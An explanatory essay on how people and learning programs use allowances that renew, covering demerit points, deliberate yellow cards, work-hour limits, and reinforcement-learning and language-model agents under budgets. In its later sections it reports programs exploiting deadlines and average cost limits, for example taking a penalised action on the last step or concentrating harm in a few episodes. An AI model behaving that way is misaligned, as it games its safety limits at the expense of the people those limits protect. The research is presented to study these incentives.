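When an agent ignores the losses its uses impose on others, a different reset rule may be best. In the four-day example, suppose each use imposes a loss of 2 on other people and is never worth more than 1 to the agent. Under a fixed window, the agent uses its unit in every period, and the overall loss, net of the agent's own gain, averages 0.31 a day. Under a rolling window, the loss is 0.26 a day because the agent uses its allowance less often. This less frequent use, which was a drawback when the uses were worthwhile, is the rolling window's main benefit here.

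Some risk allowances cover a by-product of useful work, such as a nuclear worker's radiation dose or a pilot's hours in the air, so the limit has to leave room for the work. Penalty points don't have this complication, and researchers have studied them closely.

### Why licences have points

Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2009), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, give several reasons why fines for bad driving have a practical maximum. Some drivers can't pay, very high fines encourage people to evade them, and many people think it unfair that a rich, reckless driver can pay and carry on. Bourgeon and Picard (2007), in *Point-record driving licence and road safety*, analyse licence points as an addition to fines. The threat of losing the licence deters most drivers, and the loss itself takes dangerous ones off the road.

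Bourgeon and Picard's drivers have only two levels of care. Pinquet and colleagues let care vary continuously. Let e be the driver's effort, λ(e) the yearly rate of offences at that effort, f the average fine, and u(n) the value of the driver's future with n offences on record. The driver chooses e to minimise

e + λ(e) × (f + u(n) − u(n+1)).

The part in brackets is the total penalty for another offence, which is the fine plus the harm of being one step closer to losing the licence. Pinquet and colleagues show that this penalty rises with each offence, so drivers should become more careful as they collect points. The penalty falls again when old points lapse. Drivers should also become gradually less careful as that date approaches, because a new offence will spend less time on the record alongside the old ones.

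### What drivers in Quebec did

Quebec introduced demerit points for drivers in 1978 and removes the points for each offence after two years. Drivers lost their licence at 12 points until 1990, and at 15 from then on. Pinquet and colleagues studied a sample of about 40,000 drivers, roughly 1% of the province's total. They averaged about one conviction every six years, worth 2.4 points, so most never came near the limit.

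Comparing drivers who have many points with those who have few is misleading, because bad drivers collect more points. Pinquet and colleagues used this pattern to test for deterrence. If points had no effect on behaviour, the offence rate should keep rising with the number of points, so a fall at any level would be evidence that points deter offences.

The offending rate rose with demerit points up to seven, where drivers were 2.65 times as likely to offend as those with a clean record. At nine points, the rate was 19% lower than at seven. The deterrent effect is probably larger than this drop, since drivers with nine points are likely to be worse drivers in the first place. But only 1.4% of drivers had more than seven points. Quebec's public insurer also writes to drivers who pass seven points, so the letter may account for some of the drop.

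Drivers in Norway lose their licence for six months if they collect eight points in three years. *Effects of a penalty point system on traffic violations* (2017) found that drivers with four points collected the most new points in the following year, and that drivers closer to the limit collected fewer.

The evidence on accidents is weaker. In Quebec, accident risk kept rising until drivers had ten demerit points. Pinquet and colleagues couldn't separate accidents that were the driver's fault from the rest, which would hide some of the effect. They also suggest that drivers near the limit may simply pay more attention to radar.

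Quebec also ran something close to an experiment on whether drivers use up an expiring allowance. From December 1992, the public insurer charged an extra premium every two years, which rose in steps with the points a driver had collected since the last payment, and then reset the count to zero. Just before a payment, another offence would add an expected $47.65 to the premium of a driver with two points, but only $3.43 to that of a driver with four, who was unlikely to reach the next step. A driver with four points who worked this out would have worried much less about the premium in those last weeks than a driver with two.

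Offences fell by about 15% after the reform, although Pinquet and colleagues had no comparison group to rule out other causes. They found no significant sign that drivers responded to their position on the steps, and suspect that few drivers knew the rules well enough. Unlike officials who use up a budget in September, many drivers probably don't know exactly how much of their allowance is left or when it expires, which protects other people on the road.

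### Before and after points lapse

Pinquet and colleagues couldn't confirm that drivers become less careful as their points get older. Drivers who go a long time without an offence tend to be safer, and this hid any such effect.

Chandler (2012), in *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*, tested the effect of deterrence using the records of almost three million Quebec drivers. He compared drivers who had three points due to lapse that month with drivers who had the same number of points but none due to lapse.

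| Points before the lapse | Drivers who offended in the next two months, after three points lapsed | Drivers who offended in the next two months, when no points lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| 14 | 10.7% | 5.9% |

The lapse of three points was associated with a 50% rise in offences at 10 points and a rise of more than 80% at 14. Below nine points, drivers whose points lapsed were no more likely to offend than the others. Chandler writes in the abstract that the threat of losing a licence reduces offences by 50% to 80%, but this treats the rise in offences after points lapse as a reduction. The equivalent reductions are about 34% and 45%.

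Chandler also found a gap of similar size in the two months before the points lapsed. Drivers may have been looking ahead, because Quebec adds points on conviction, typically about two months after the offence. An offence committed shortly before the old points lapse therefore often counts only after they are gone. Drivers who would lose their licence if convicted take three to four months longer than others to reach a conviction, so some of them are probably delaying on purpose. Delay doesn't have this advantage in South Australia, where points apply from the date of the offence, according to Law Handbook SA.

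The other explanation is that the two groups already differed. Drivers whose points were not about to lapse had, on average, picked up their points more recently, and people may drive carefully for a while after any conviction. The estimated effect is also only about a third as strong at 11 points as at 10. Chandler's study is good evidence that drivers near the limit become less careful around a lapse, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

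### Fines, points and other people's licences

In July 2022 Queensland raised all its speeding fines, but it raised demerit points only for drivers caught 11 or 12 km/h over the limit. Their points went from 1 to 3 and their fine from A$183 to A$431. In *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) compared drivers caught just before and just after the change. Among drivers subject to the points increase, the share who reoffended within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%. They found no effect on drivers who faced only higher fines.

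This suggests that points deter drivers in a way that fines don't, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of points, because the first group's fine also rose more, by 136% compared with 41% to 68% for the others in the study. Gauriot and Wisniewska therefore credit the combination of points and fines.

The reform also gave people a stronger reason to use someone else's allowance. Queensland sends a camera fine to the vehicle's owner, who can name another person as the driver. Fixed cameras photograph the driver's face, but mobile ones may photograph the car from behind. After the reform, owners passed on 30% to 60% more of the mobile-camera fines that now carried extra points, though from a base of under 2%. The rise isn't quite statistically significant in Gauriot and Wisniewska's main test, and their data can't show which owners were lying. But there was no such rise for fixed cameras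 or for offences whose points stayed the same, as one would expect if some owners were protecting their licences.

Drivers may also choose which offences to use their points on. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) find that Italian drivers shifted from seat-belt offences to violations that benefited them more, as people with a budget do. This could put others in more danger even if drivers used the same number of points, because a driver without a seat belt mainly risks their own life.

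The deterrent also seems to wear off. *Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies* (Abay and Kahsay, 2018) found that the effect of Danish points faded after the first two years, while the stricter punishment of conditional licence suspension had lasting effects. Danish points stay on the record for three years, so expiry can't explain why the effect began to fade. *How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, reports a review of 24 studies in which crashes, deaths and injuries fell by 15% to 20% at first, but the improvement had disappeared after a year and a half. SWOV attributes short-lived effects to a low chance of getting caught.

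### Resets that drivers have to earn

Licence points can be restored after a period without offences rather than on a set date. A full French licence carries 12 points. According to *Demerit points system* (2019), from the French road-safety observatory ONISR, drivers who have lost several get them all back after two years without another offence, or three years if the offences were more serious. Another offence just before the reset would delay it, which gives drivers a reason for care that a fixed reset date would not.

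| How points leave the record | Effect of a minor offence the day before the reset |
|---|---|
| Each offence lapses after two years (Quebec) | The old points still lapse on time |
| All points clear at the end of a cycle (China) | The new points clear almost at once, if the driver pays the fine in time |
| All points clear after a period without offences (France) | The driver has to start the period again |

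Under the French rule, a driver loses the most progress by offending just before the reset, so drivers who are close to it have a strong reason to be careful. The incentive is weakest straight after an offence, when the reward is two years away. A smaller, quicker reward may help at that stage. New South Wales takes one point off early for a year of clean driving, according to the NSW Government's *Make it the season to drive safely*.

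An earned reset works only for allowances that the quota-setter hopes will go unused. Congress, for example, couldn't sensibly renew an agency's budget on condition that the agency had spent nothing for two years.

### Footballers who want a yellow card

Football has clear cases of people using up a risk allowance on purpose. Referees show a yellow card for a foul or other misconduct, and a player who collects enough of them in a competition misses the next match. In Germany's top league, the Bundesliga, the fifth card brings the ban. Serving the ban resets the player's count.

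A player with four yellow cards can choose when to miss a match, because a fifth card brings a ban. According to *Strategic investment decisions in multi-stage contests with heterogeneous players* (Deutscher, Sahm and colleagues, 2021), about 72% of these players get their fifth card within five matches anyway, so it makes sense to take it just before a match that the team will almost certainly win or lose. In 2016, two Werder Bremen midfielders did this before a match against Bayern Munich, the league leaders, which Bremen lost 5–0. They later admitted planning it, and the German football association fined them €20,000.

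The best-known case is Sergio Ramos, Real Madrid's captain. In February 2019, Real were winning 2–1 at Ajax in the first of two Champions League matches between the teams. Ramos fouled an opponent in the 89th minute and got his third card of the competition, which meant a one-match ban. According to The Morning's *Real Madrid gets two game European ban for deliberate booking*, UEFA, the European football association, clears players' card counts only after the quarter-finals. If Ramos had avoided the card, getting one in the second match would have kept him out of the first quarter-final match.

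Ramos told an interviewer that he "would be lying" if he said the yellow card wasn't intentional. Malay Mail (2019) reported that UEFA then doubled his ban to two matches for "clearly receiving a yellow card on purpose", so he stood to miss the quarter-final match after all. Ajax won the second match 4–1 without him, and Real went out. UEFA had punished another Real player, Dani Carvajal, in the same way the season before, according to Channels TV's *Sergio Ramos gets two match European ban* (2019). An extra ban removes the advantage, but only when UEFA can show that the player meant to get the card, and few players will admit that publicly.

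Deutscher and colleagues looked for the same behaviour across five Bundesliga seasons. They used players' market values to measure how unequal the two teams in each match were. Players one card short of a ban were about 1.5 percentage points, or 11%, more likely to get a card for each standard deviation increase in the inequality of the next match. They were less likely to get a card when the match after that, for which they would return, was lopsided. Both patterns were stronger late in matches, when a player is less likely to get a second card and be sent off. This doesn't prove intent, because some players may just tackle more freely when a ban would matter little to them.

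Although players can exploit the rule by getting carded deliberately, the threat of a ban usually makes them more careful. In *Does the Threat of Suspension Curb Dangerous Behavior in Soccer?*, VanDerwerken, Rothert and Nguelifack (2018) found that players one card away from a one-match ban in the 2011–12 English Premier League season committed about 12% fewer fouls than those two cards away. The reduction was about 23% when the ban would last two matches.

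### Limits with more than one window

Some safety rules limit the same activity over two or more time periods, because harm can come from a high total as well as from a short burst.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that a worker's dose average no more than 20 millisieverts a year over five years and never exceed 50 in a single year. The five-year limit controls the total, which matters most for the long-term risk of cancer. Without it, a worker could receive 250 millisieverts in five years instead of 100. The yearly ceiling stops a worker from receiving the whole 100 in one year.

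The commission's five-year periods are fixed blocks, so a worker's doses can be concentrated around the boundary between two of them. A worker who had received nothing for three years could take 50 millisieverts in each of the last two years of one block and the first two years of the next, for a total of 200 in four years. British regulations prevent this by allowing no more than 100 in any five consecutive calendar years, although a worker could still receive 50 in December and another 50 in January.

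Employers also have a duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, so they may not treat the limit as an allowance to use up. Like the fine for speeding, this duty gives people a reason to avoid harm well below the limit. The duty also matters for total harm, because a manager could meet every individual limit by rotating more workers through a dangerous job.

European airline pilots may fly at most 100 hours in any 28 days, 900 in a calendar year and 1,000 in any 12 consecutive months. The 28-day limit prevents exhausting schedules over a few weeks, and the calendar-year limit restricts the long-run average. With only those two limits, a pilot could fly about 650 hours in the second half of one year and 650 in the first half of the next. The rolling 12-month limit reduces the total for those 12 months from 1,300 hours to 1,000. A rolling limit of 900 could replace both annual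 limits, but it would leave airlines less flexibility around the new year.

US truck drivers have a rolling limit on their hours that they can reset by resting. Those whose companies operate every day may not drive after 70 hours on duty in eight days, which averages about 61 hours a week. Since 2004, however, a driver who takes 34 hours off in a row has been able to start a new count.

The restart makes much longer weeks possible. A driver can work five 14-hour shifts, with the required 10 hours off between them, and use up the 70-hour allowance in 110 hours. The driver can begin again after 34 hours off, which is 144 hours, or exactly six days, after the first shift began. Seventy hours every six days is about 82 hours a week.

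In 2013 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration limited drivers to one restart of the count every 168 hours and required the time off to include two periods between 1 and 5 a.m. The weekly limit on restarts reduced the maximum average work week from 82 hours to 70. The agency added the night requirement because 34 hours off can include only one full night, and it wanted drivers to recover when people sleep best. Trucking companies objected that the night requirement would put more trucks on the road in the morning rush hour.

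Congress suspended both conditions in December 2014 and ordered a study. Researchers followed more than 200 drivers for up to five months, using tests of alertness, sleep monitors and on-board cameras. In 2017 the Department of Transportation concluded that the study had not found a net benefit from the conditions for safety, fatigue, health or the drivers' operations, so the suspended rules never came back into force.

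That is weaker evidence against the conditions than it sounds. Serious crashes are so rare that a study of this size could detect only a very large difference in them. We can also learn little from the study about 82-hour weeks unless many of the drivers worked them, and few drivers have a schedule that fits the limits so exactly. The conditions may have made little difference because most drivers weren't using their full allowance anyway.

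## What learning algorithms do under renewing budgets

Truck drivers may leave part of their allowance unused because they are tired or want to go home, but a learning program has an incentive to do so only if its reward provides one. Whether it uses up or saves an expiring allowance depends largely on how much it discounts later rewards, whether it can observe the date and its remaining allowance, and whether its training episodes end at the reset. Designers usually make these choices for reasons unrelated to the allowance.

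### Impatience and hidden dates

Most programs that learn by trial and error use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step the program must wait. With a factor of 0.5 a day, a reward tomorrow counts half as much as the same reward today. In the four-day example, an agent with this factor accepts anything above 0.27 on day 1, whereas a patient agent would hold out for 0.70. Its minimums on the next three days are 0.27, 0.25 and 0. The average value it gets per period, measured without discounting, is 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the patient agent.

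The impatient agent rarely wastes its unit on the last day, because it still has one then in only 2% of periods. But in 19% of periods it uses the unit on something worth less than 0.4, about twice as often as the patient agent, and most of these uses come on day 1. An auditor who checked only for a rush before the reset would therefore think the impatient agent behaved better than the patient one.

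A discount factor of 0.5 a day is less extreme than it looks, because programs apply the discount at every step. The same factor per step can therefore lead a program to save carefully or not at all, depending on how often it acts. With a common factor of 0.99, a program that makes one decision an hour gives tomorrow's reward a weight of 0.79 and next week's a weight of 0.18. A program that makes a decision every minute gives tomorrow's reward less than a millionth of its full weight, so it has almost no reason to save a daily allowance for the evening.

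A patient program that can't observe the date has to use the same standard every day, ideally about 0.53. It never uses its unit just because the unit is about to expire, which may suit the quota-setter. If each use costs the quota-setter more than about 0.46, the quota-setter gains more from this program than from one that can observe the date, even though neither program takes that cost into account.

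However, the program may not find the best standard. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains why. Many methods estimate the value of a situation by adding the reward the program has just received to its estimate for the next situation. At the end of an episode there is no next situation, so they count only the reward. If the program has no information about the time, it can't distinguish these cases, and its estimate averages them.

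In the four-day example, let c be the program's estimate of what waiting is worth. By its own estimate, a unit that it still has tomorrow is worth (1 + c²)/2. But some of its waits happen on day 4, when there is no tomorrow. If the program always acts on its current estimates, these make up a share c³/(1 + c + c² + c³) of all its waits. The estimate therefore settles where

c = (1 + c²)/2 × (1 + c + c²)/(1 + c + c² + c³),

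which gives c = 0.62. That is too selective, and the program leaves its unit unused in 15% of periods. It hoards because of an error in its estimates, since it has no later need to insure against.

| Agent | Lowest value accepted, days 1 to 4 | Value earned per period | Periods with a use worth less than 0.4 | Periods with no use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, sees the date | 0.70, 0.63, 0.50, 0 | 0.74 | 9% | 0 |
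| Discounts by half each day, sees the date | 0.27, 0.27, 0.25, 0 | 0.63 | 19% | 0 |
| Patient, can't see the date, best standard | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0 | 8% |
| Patient, can't see the date, averages its estimates | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0 | 15% |

A program also needs to see how much allowance it has left, because otherwise it has to apply the same standard for spending whether its allowance is full or nearly gone.

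Programs that are given the remaining time learn to exploit a deadline. Pardo and colleagues describe a task in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, but the agent loses a point for every step it spends in the trap. The best plan is to jump on the last step, because the episode ends before the penalties begin. A program can learn this if it is given the remaining time; otherwise, it does best never to jump. A driver who runs a red light the day before the points clear is using the same plan.

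Deadlines also make programs take risks to reach a target. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, a car in a slow queue must reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 80%, but has a 10% chance of a crash. If the car is one place from the exit with two moves left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails. This succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking at once. With one move left, it should overtake. The program that was given the time left learned to adjust its risk-taking to it, while the others learned to behave the same way however much time was left.

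### Where training episodes end

Designers often train a program in short episodes, even for a job with no natural end, because frequent restarts give it more varied experience. The end of each episode then acts as a reset that exists only in training.

Ending each training episode at the reset does no harm if the allowance expires then, because nothing the agent does in one period affects the next. Under carryover, it does matter. An agent that can carry over one unit, and has only one left on day 4, should refuse anything worth less than 0.68. A program trained in separate four-day episodes learns a threshold of 0 instead, because its training never includes the next period, and it uses a unit it could have kept. For the same reason, it won't learn to use up its allowance to protect the next grant. To respond to carryover or a ratchet, a program needs training episodes that span several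 periods, or some other way to value what it has left at the end.

In a method proposed by Pardo and colleagues, when a training episode stops only because time has run out, the program adds an estimate of the reward it would have gone on to earn if the task had continued. They tested this on a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward. When the time limit was real, a robot that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end, which gained some distance but made it fall over. With the new method, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

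Designers can also force a program to use its whole allowance. In *Learning When to Refine* (2026), a program decides when to spend a fixed number of corrections on a running simulation. The software blocks any choice that would prevent the program from using all its corrections by the end. This makes comparisons between methods fair, because each uses the same number of corrections. A deployed agent under the same rule would have to spend its remaining allowance even when the last opportunities were poor.

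Designers can avoid some of these problems by leaving out the discount and showing the program its balance. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this for language-model agents.

### Learning what is worth buying

In the four-day example, the agent knows how likely each value is. A real program often has to use some of its allowance to learn what its options are worth. Researchers study this as *bandits with knapsacks*. In each round, the learner picks one of several options, called arms after the levers on slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), and then sees the reward and how much of the budget that option used. A single budget covers all the rounds, and the learner can skip a round without using any of it.

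Suppose the budget allows an average use of 0.5 units a round. One option earns a reward of 0.9 and uses 0.8 units, and another earns 0.4 and uses 0.2. The best plan chooses each option half the time and earns an average of 0.65 a round. Choosing only the first option, and skipping some rounds to stay within budget, would earn about 0.56. A learning algorithm starts without these figures, and its *regret* is how much less reward it earns than the best plan in a stated class. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, four times as many rounds only double it, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

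In most of this research, the learner gets its whole budget at the start. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks*, instead require total cost to stay within c × t at every round t. This is a token bucket that starts empty and has no maximum, so unused allowance never expires. Because costs vary, a learner that tries to spend exactly c a round will keep running into the limit and having to skip rounds. Their algorithm spends slightly less than the limit allows, to build a reserve for high-cost options. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does for good algorithms with a single total budget. In simulations it earned considerably more reward than a standard algorithm that skipped a round whenever it might break the limit.

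Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, include an allowance that renews on a schedule. It limits how often the learner may ask for feedback, such as a user's rating of a recommendation, while the learner can act as often as it likes. Every N rounds it may ask B₀ more questions. With A options and T rounds, its regret is at most of the order of

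√(A × T × N / B₀).

The bound comes from adding up the learner's uncertainty in each round, which is about √(A/B) after it has received B questions in total. In the s-th period that total is B₀ × s, so the period adds N × √(A/(B₀s)). Adding up all T/N periods gives the formula, apart from a constant. The bound depends on the ratio of N to B₀, so 10 questions every 100 rounds give the same bound as 100 every 1,000. A learner with one question per ten rounds has a bound about three times as large as that of a learner that can ask in every round.

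Unused questions carry over in full in this model, so it can't show the effects of expiry. Feedback is also an unusual resource because an answer is more useful the earlier the learner gets it. When situations arise at random, asking whenever possible works well, and the learner gains nothing by saving questions.

That changes if the situations depend on when the allowance renews. Efroni and colleagues describe an opponent who presents one kind of user whenever a new question becomes available and another kind at all other times. A learner that uses each question immediately never finds out what the second kind wants, so it keeps losing at the same rate. The same problem could arise without an opponent if a weekly allowance renewed every Monday and the program used it up that morning, because the program would learn only about Monday's users. Efroni and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by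 asking only when its uncertainty is large compared with what its budget could resolve.

In other models, the learner's own actions restore the budget. In *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi, 2026), the learner recovers some of its resources by doing nothing, much as a truck driver restores a weekly allowance by resting. Let ρ be the starting budget per round and β the amount an idle round restores. Even if an opponent chooses the opportunities, the learner can secure about (ρ + β)/(1 + β) of what it could earn with no budget limit. If ρ is 0.2, that share is a fifth when idling restores nothing and a third when β is also 0.2. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) prove a similar guarantee in *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* for learners that see rewards and costs only after they act. Both guarantees cover the worst case, so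 they reveal little about when such learners would usually spend.

### When to spend a budget

A learner that knows the value of today's opportunity still can't tell whether a better one will come later. Suppose it has 500 units to spend on 1,000 opportunities, one unit each. The first 500 opportunities are worth 0.5 each, and the other 500 will either all be worth 1 or all be worth nothing. If it spends x units in the first half, it falls short of the best possible result by 0.5x in the good case and by 250 − 0.5x in the bad one. Spending 250 units minimises the worst-case loss, which is then 125 in both cases. With ten times as many units and opportunities, the loss would also be ten times as large, so learning can't reduce the average loss per opportunity.

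Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, show that this loss depends on how differently the rival plans spend over time. They measure this difference by D, the largest gap at any date between a plan's total spending so far and that of a baseline schedule. If the learner sees each opportunity's value and cost before deciding, and can take part of an opportunity, its regret is of order D, apart from a small factor for the number of plans. If it doesn't see them first, its regret also includes a term that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

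In one example, red and blue balls arrive in turn, each with its own value, and the learner can pick up half as many balls as arrive. The aim is to do nearly as well as taking all the red balls or all the blue ones. The numbers of balls taken under these two plans never differ by more than one, and the learner's regret stays below a constant however long the sequence. If the balls arrive in blocks of 100 of each colour, the regret can be about a hundred times as large.

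Braverman and colleagues study one fixed budget, but the same reasoning suggests that renewal can help a learner. A learner with an annual budget can test whether saving helps only once a year, while one with a weekly allowance can test it 52 times and learn, for example, that the best opportunities tend to come on Fridays. This works only if the weeks are similar, and the learner can no longer move allowance from a poor week to a good one.

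### Learning under a rolling window

*Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) studies limits that apply to every run of w consecutive rounds. It shows that using the same amount each round is optimal when w divides the total number of rounds, the agent's possible actions form a continuous range, the limit does not depend on the order of actions within a window, and extra use brings constant or diminishing returns.

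If a plan obeys the rule, the total it uses over any w consecutive rounds can be spread evenly over those rounds without breaking the rule. With diminishing returns, the even spread earns at least as much.

If the window length w doesn't divide the number of rounds evenly, an agent can earn more by using its budget in bursts than at a constant rate, because the task ends partway through a window. Suppose an agent may use at most 1 unit in any five consecutive rounds, earns 1 per unit, and has six rounds. Using 0.2 units every round earns 1.2. Using a whole unit in round 1 and another in round 6 earns 2, and is allowed because no five-round window includes both rounds.

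Constant use is optimal only because every round offers the same returns. In the four-day example the opportunities vary, so the agent under a rolling window does better by waiting for one worth at least 0.45.

A window rule can also make learning impossible. If it requires all the actions within each window to be identical, the first action fixes every later one, so a learner that guesses wrong can never correct its mistake. Hosseini and colleagues show that an ordinary cap on total use doesn't cause this problem, because an agent can move from one permitted steady level to another in w − 1 rounds without breaking the cap.

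They also tested their methods on data from a Chinese video platform, with a limit on how often the program could recommend each category within a window. Over 5,000 recommendations, two methods that always stayed within the limit got 2% to 3% fewer clicks than a program that ignored it. A third method, which penalised breaking the limit, broke it 4,163 times, nearly as often as the program that ignored it (4,241), but got no more clicks than the better of the first two. In a second test, the methods chose between language models under a cost limit for every five queries, and obeying the limit made almost no difference to answer quality.

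### Average limits on harm

Researchers use similar methods to keep robots from hitting things, which would do more damage than breaking a limit on repetitive videos. They usually describe the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*. In each state, the program chooses an action, which earns a reward, may incur a safety cost, and sets the probability of each next state. The program must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost per episode below a limit d.

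A common training method multiplies the cost by a penalty rate and subtracts the result from the reward. The rate rises while average cost is above the limit, d, and falls while it is below. Once the program is comfortably within the limit, the rate can fall to zero, and extra harm then no longer reduces the program's score. Training therefore favours using the whole risk allowance, whereas a driver still pays a fine for each offence. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found this pattern in simulated navigation tasks, where programs with larger cost budgets took more direct routes through hazards and earned more reward.

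An average limit also allows a program to concentrate harm in some episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a program with a limit of 25 that has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within the limit. The program may even gain from this. Suppose a safe route earns 10 at no cost, and a dangerous one earns 20 at a cost of 100. The program does best by taking the dangerous route in a quarter of its episodes, which brings its average cost to exactly 25. In effect, an average limit lets the program save unused risk for later episodes, or borrow it from them, without any cap.

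The algorithms in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) can break a limit in single rounds as long as the total over all rounds nearly complies. If the learner uses too much, it enters a recovery phase in which it makes only safe choices. This is reasonable for an advertising budget, but not when a single violation can do lasting harm, as in a car crash.

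Discounting creates another gap. Many programs discount future costs as well as future rewards, and with a factor of 0.99 a collision 500 steps from now counts for less than 1% of a collision today. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a program can therefore satisfy a limit on discounted cost while its long-run average is too high. Their algorithm, designed for tasks that never reset, tracks how far total cost is above or below what the permitted rate allows, and penalises further cost only when the total is above. Both regret and excess cost then grow roughly with the square root of time. But after a long period of low cost, the program can incur a run of costs without penalty, as if it had saved up its allowance.

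### Showing the program its remaining budget

A stricter limit applies to each episode separately, so the allowance resets at the start of every episode and none of it carries over. The right action then depends on how much budget is left. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that, in its setting, the remaining budget is the only information about past harm that the program needs.

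Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn this into a general method. They add the remaining budget to what the program observes, subtract each cost as it occurs, and replace the ordinary reward with a large penalty once the balance falls below zero. A program trained this way can also work with budgets it wasn't trained on. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) also changes the starting budget as training goes on, which can reduce violations while the program is still learning.

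A visible balance helps a program stay within the limit, but it also shows the program when it has allowance to spare. If the program also knows that the episode is about to end, it has the same incentive as the agent on day 4 to take any risk that fits within the balance and brings even a small reward.

A safety filter can have this problem too. The filter in Tomashevskiy (2026), *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, checks each action a driving program proposes and replaces it if its risk is above a threshold. The basic threshold is the remaining budget divided by the remaining number of steps. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, it starts at 0.1. If the car has used none of the budget after 90 steps, the threshold has risen to 1, and if the budget were still unused before the last step, it would be 10. The web client that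 divides its remaining quota by its remaining seconds makes the same calculation. Tomashevskiy's filter also tightens the threshold in dense or changing traffic, which limits this rise but doesn't eliminate it.

In four simulated driving tasks, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The comparison was with the same program without a filter, so it doesn't show whether a threshold that depends on the budget is better than a fixed one.

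Tetteh and Fleming's results are less encouraging. They tested five standard safe-learning algorithms in simulations where a robot moves to goals or buttons among hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. They ran each trained program for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst. Across the algorithms and tasks, this average ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

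Their title, which calls such programs "safe on average", fits only one of their nine results. In the other eight, the average cost was well above the limit of 25. The exception had an average cost of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139, but it earned only about a ninth as much reward as the best programs on the same task. In these tests, the algorithms' failure to meet the limit was therefore a larger problem than the use of an average to define it.

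Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter methods on the navigation tasks, including a visible remaining budget with a penalty for going below zero, but none of them worked. As they tightened the constraints, the robots earned almost no reward, and the average cost of the worst episodes still stayed above about 130. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods met the limit and kept a high reward, including one that trained the program with a smaller budget than the real one. These methods probably worked because a robot can run well below the speed limit, whereas the hazards in the navigation tasks often lie on the way to the goal. Showing a program its remaining budget doesn't help much if it hasn't found a safe way to do the task.

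### Comparing the reset rules themselves

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the same learner under different reset rules and compares the results. Hosseini and colleagues compare several algorithms under one kind of rule. The work on changing safety budgets during training varies the size of the allowance, but not how it renews. Most of the other models have a single budget or let unused budget accumulate, so they don't include expiry.

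The four-day example would make a simple test. A patient learner that can see the date and its balance should lower its standard to zero under a fixed window, but only slightly if it can carry over one unit. Under a rolling window or random resets, it should keep the same standard whenever it has a unit. The experimenter would have to repeat the test with different discount factors and with the date hidden. Otherwise, a reset rule might seem to have stopped a learner from wasting its last unit, when the learner had been too impatient to save one.

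## Language-model agents and metered AI use

In a language-model agent, a model such as Claude or Gemini chooses each step of a task, such as which web search to run next. A designer may give the agent a budget for one task, such as 100 searches. The agent may also run on a person's subscription and use up their weekly allowance, in which case that person usually decides which tasks are worth using it for. There is much better evidence on how well agents manage a budget than on how subscribers respond to resets.

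### Agents with searches to spare

An agent that has no running count of its budget may leave most of it unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 1,266 hard research questions and varied how many web searches they could run on each.

| Searches allowed | Searches used by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct answers | Searches used by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct answers |
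|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% | 22.8 | 9.0% |
| 50 | 14.0 | 12.4% | 28.9 | 9.7% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 29.9 | 10.0% |

With 100 searches available per question, Pro used 14 on average and got seven out of eight questions wrong. It usually stopped because it had settled on an answer or was stuck. Each question had its own budget, so the agent had no reason to save searches, and its low use wasn't hoarding.

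Liu and colleagues then added a message after each search that stated how many searches the agent had used and how many remained. With a limit of 100 searches, Pro's accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%, a modest gain given that results varied by about a point between runs. With the message and a limit of 10, its accuracy was 12.8%, about the same as with 100 searches and no message.

The message helped much more in a test on 500 software problems, where the limit was tight. Gemini 3 Flash, limited to 50 commands per problem, solved 36.8% without the running count and 55.4% with it. It used about 46 commands either way, so it must have used them better. However, the message also told the agent to make the best use of what it had left, and the agent received advice at the start on how to act at different budget levels. The experiment can't separate the effect of the count from that of the advice.

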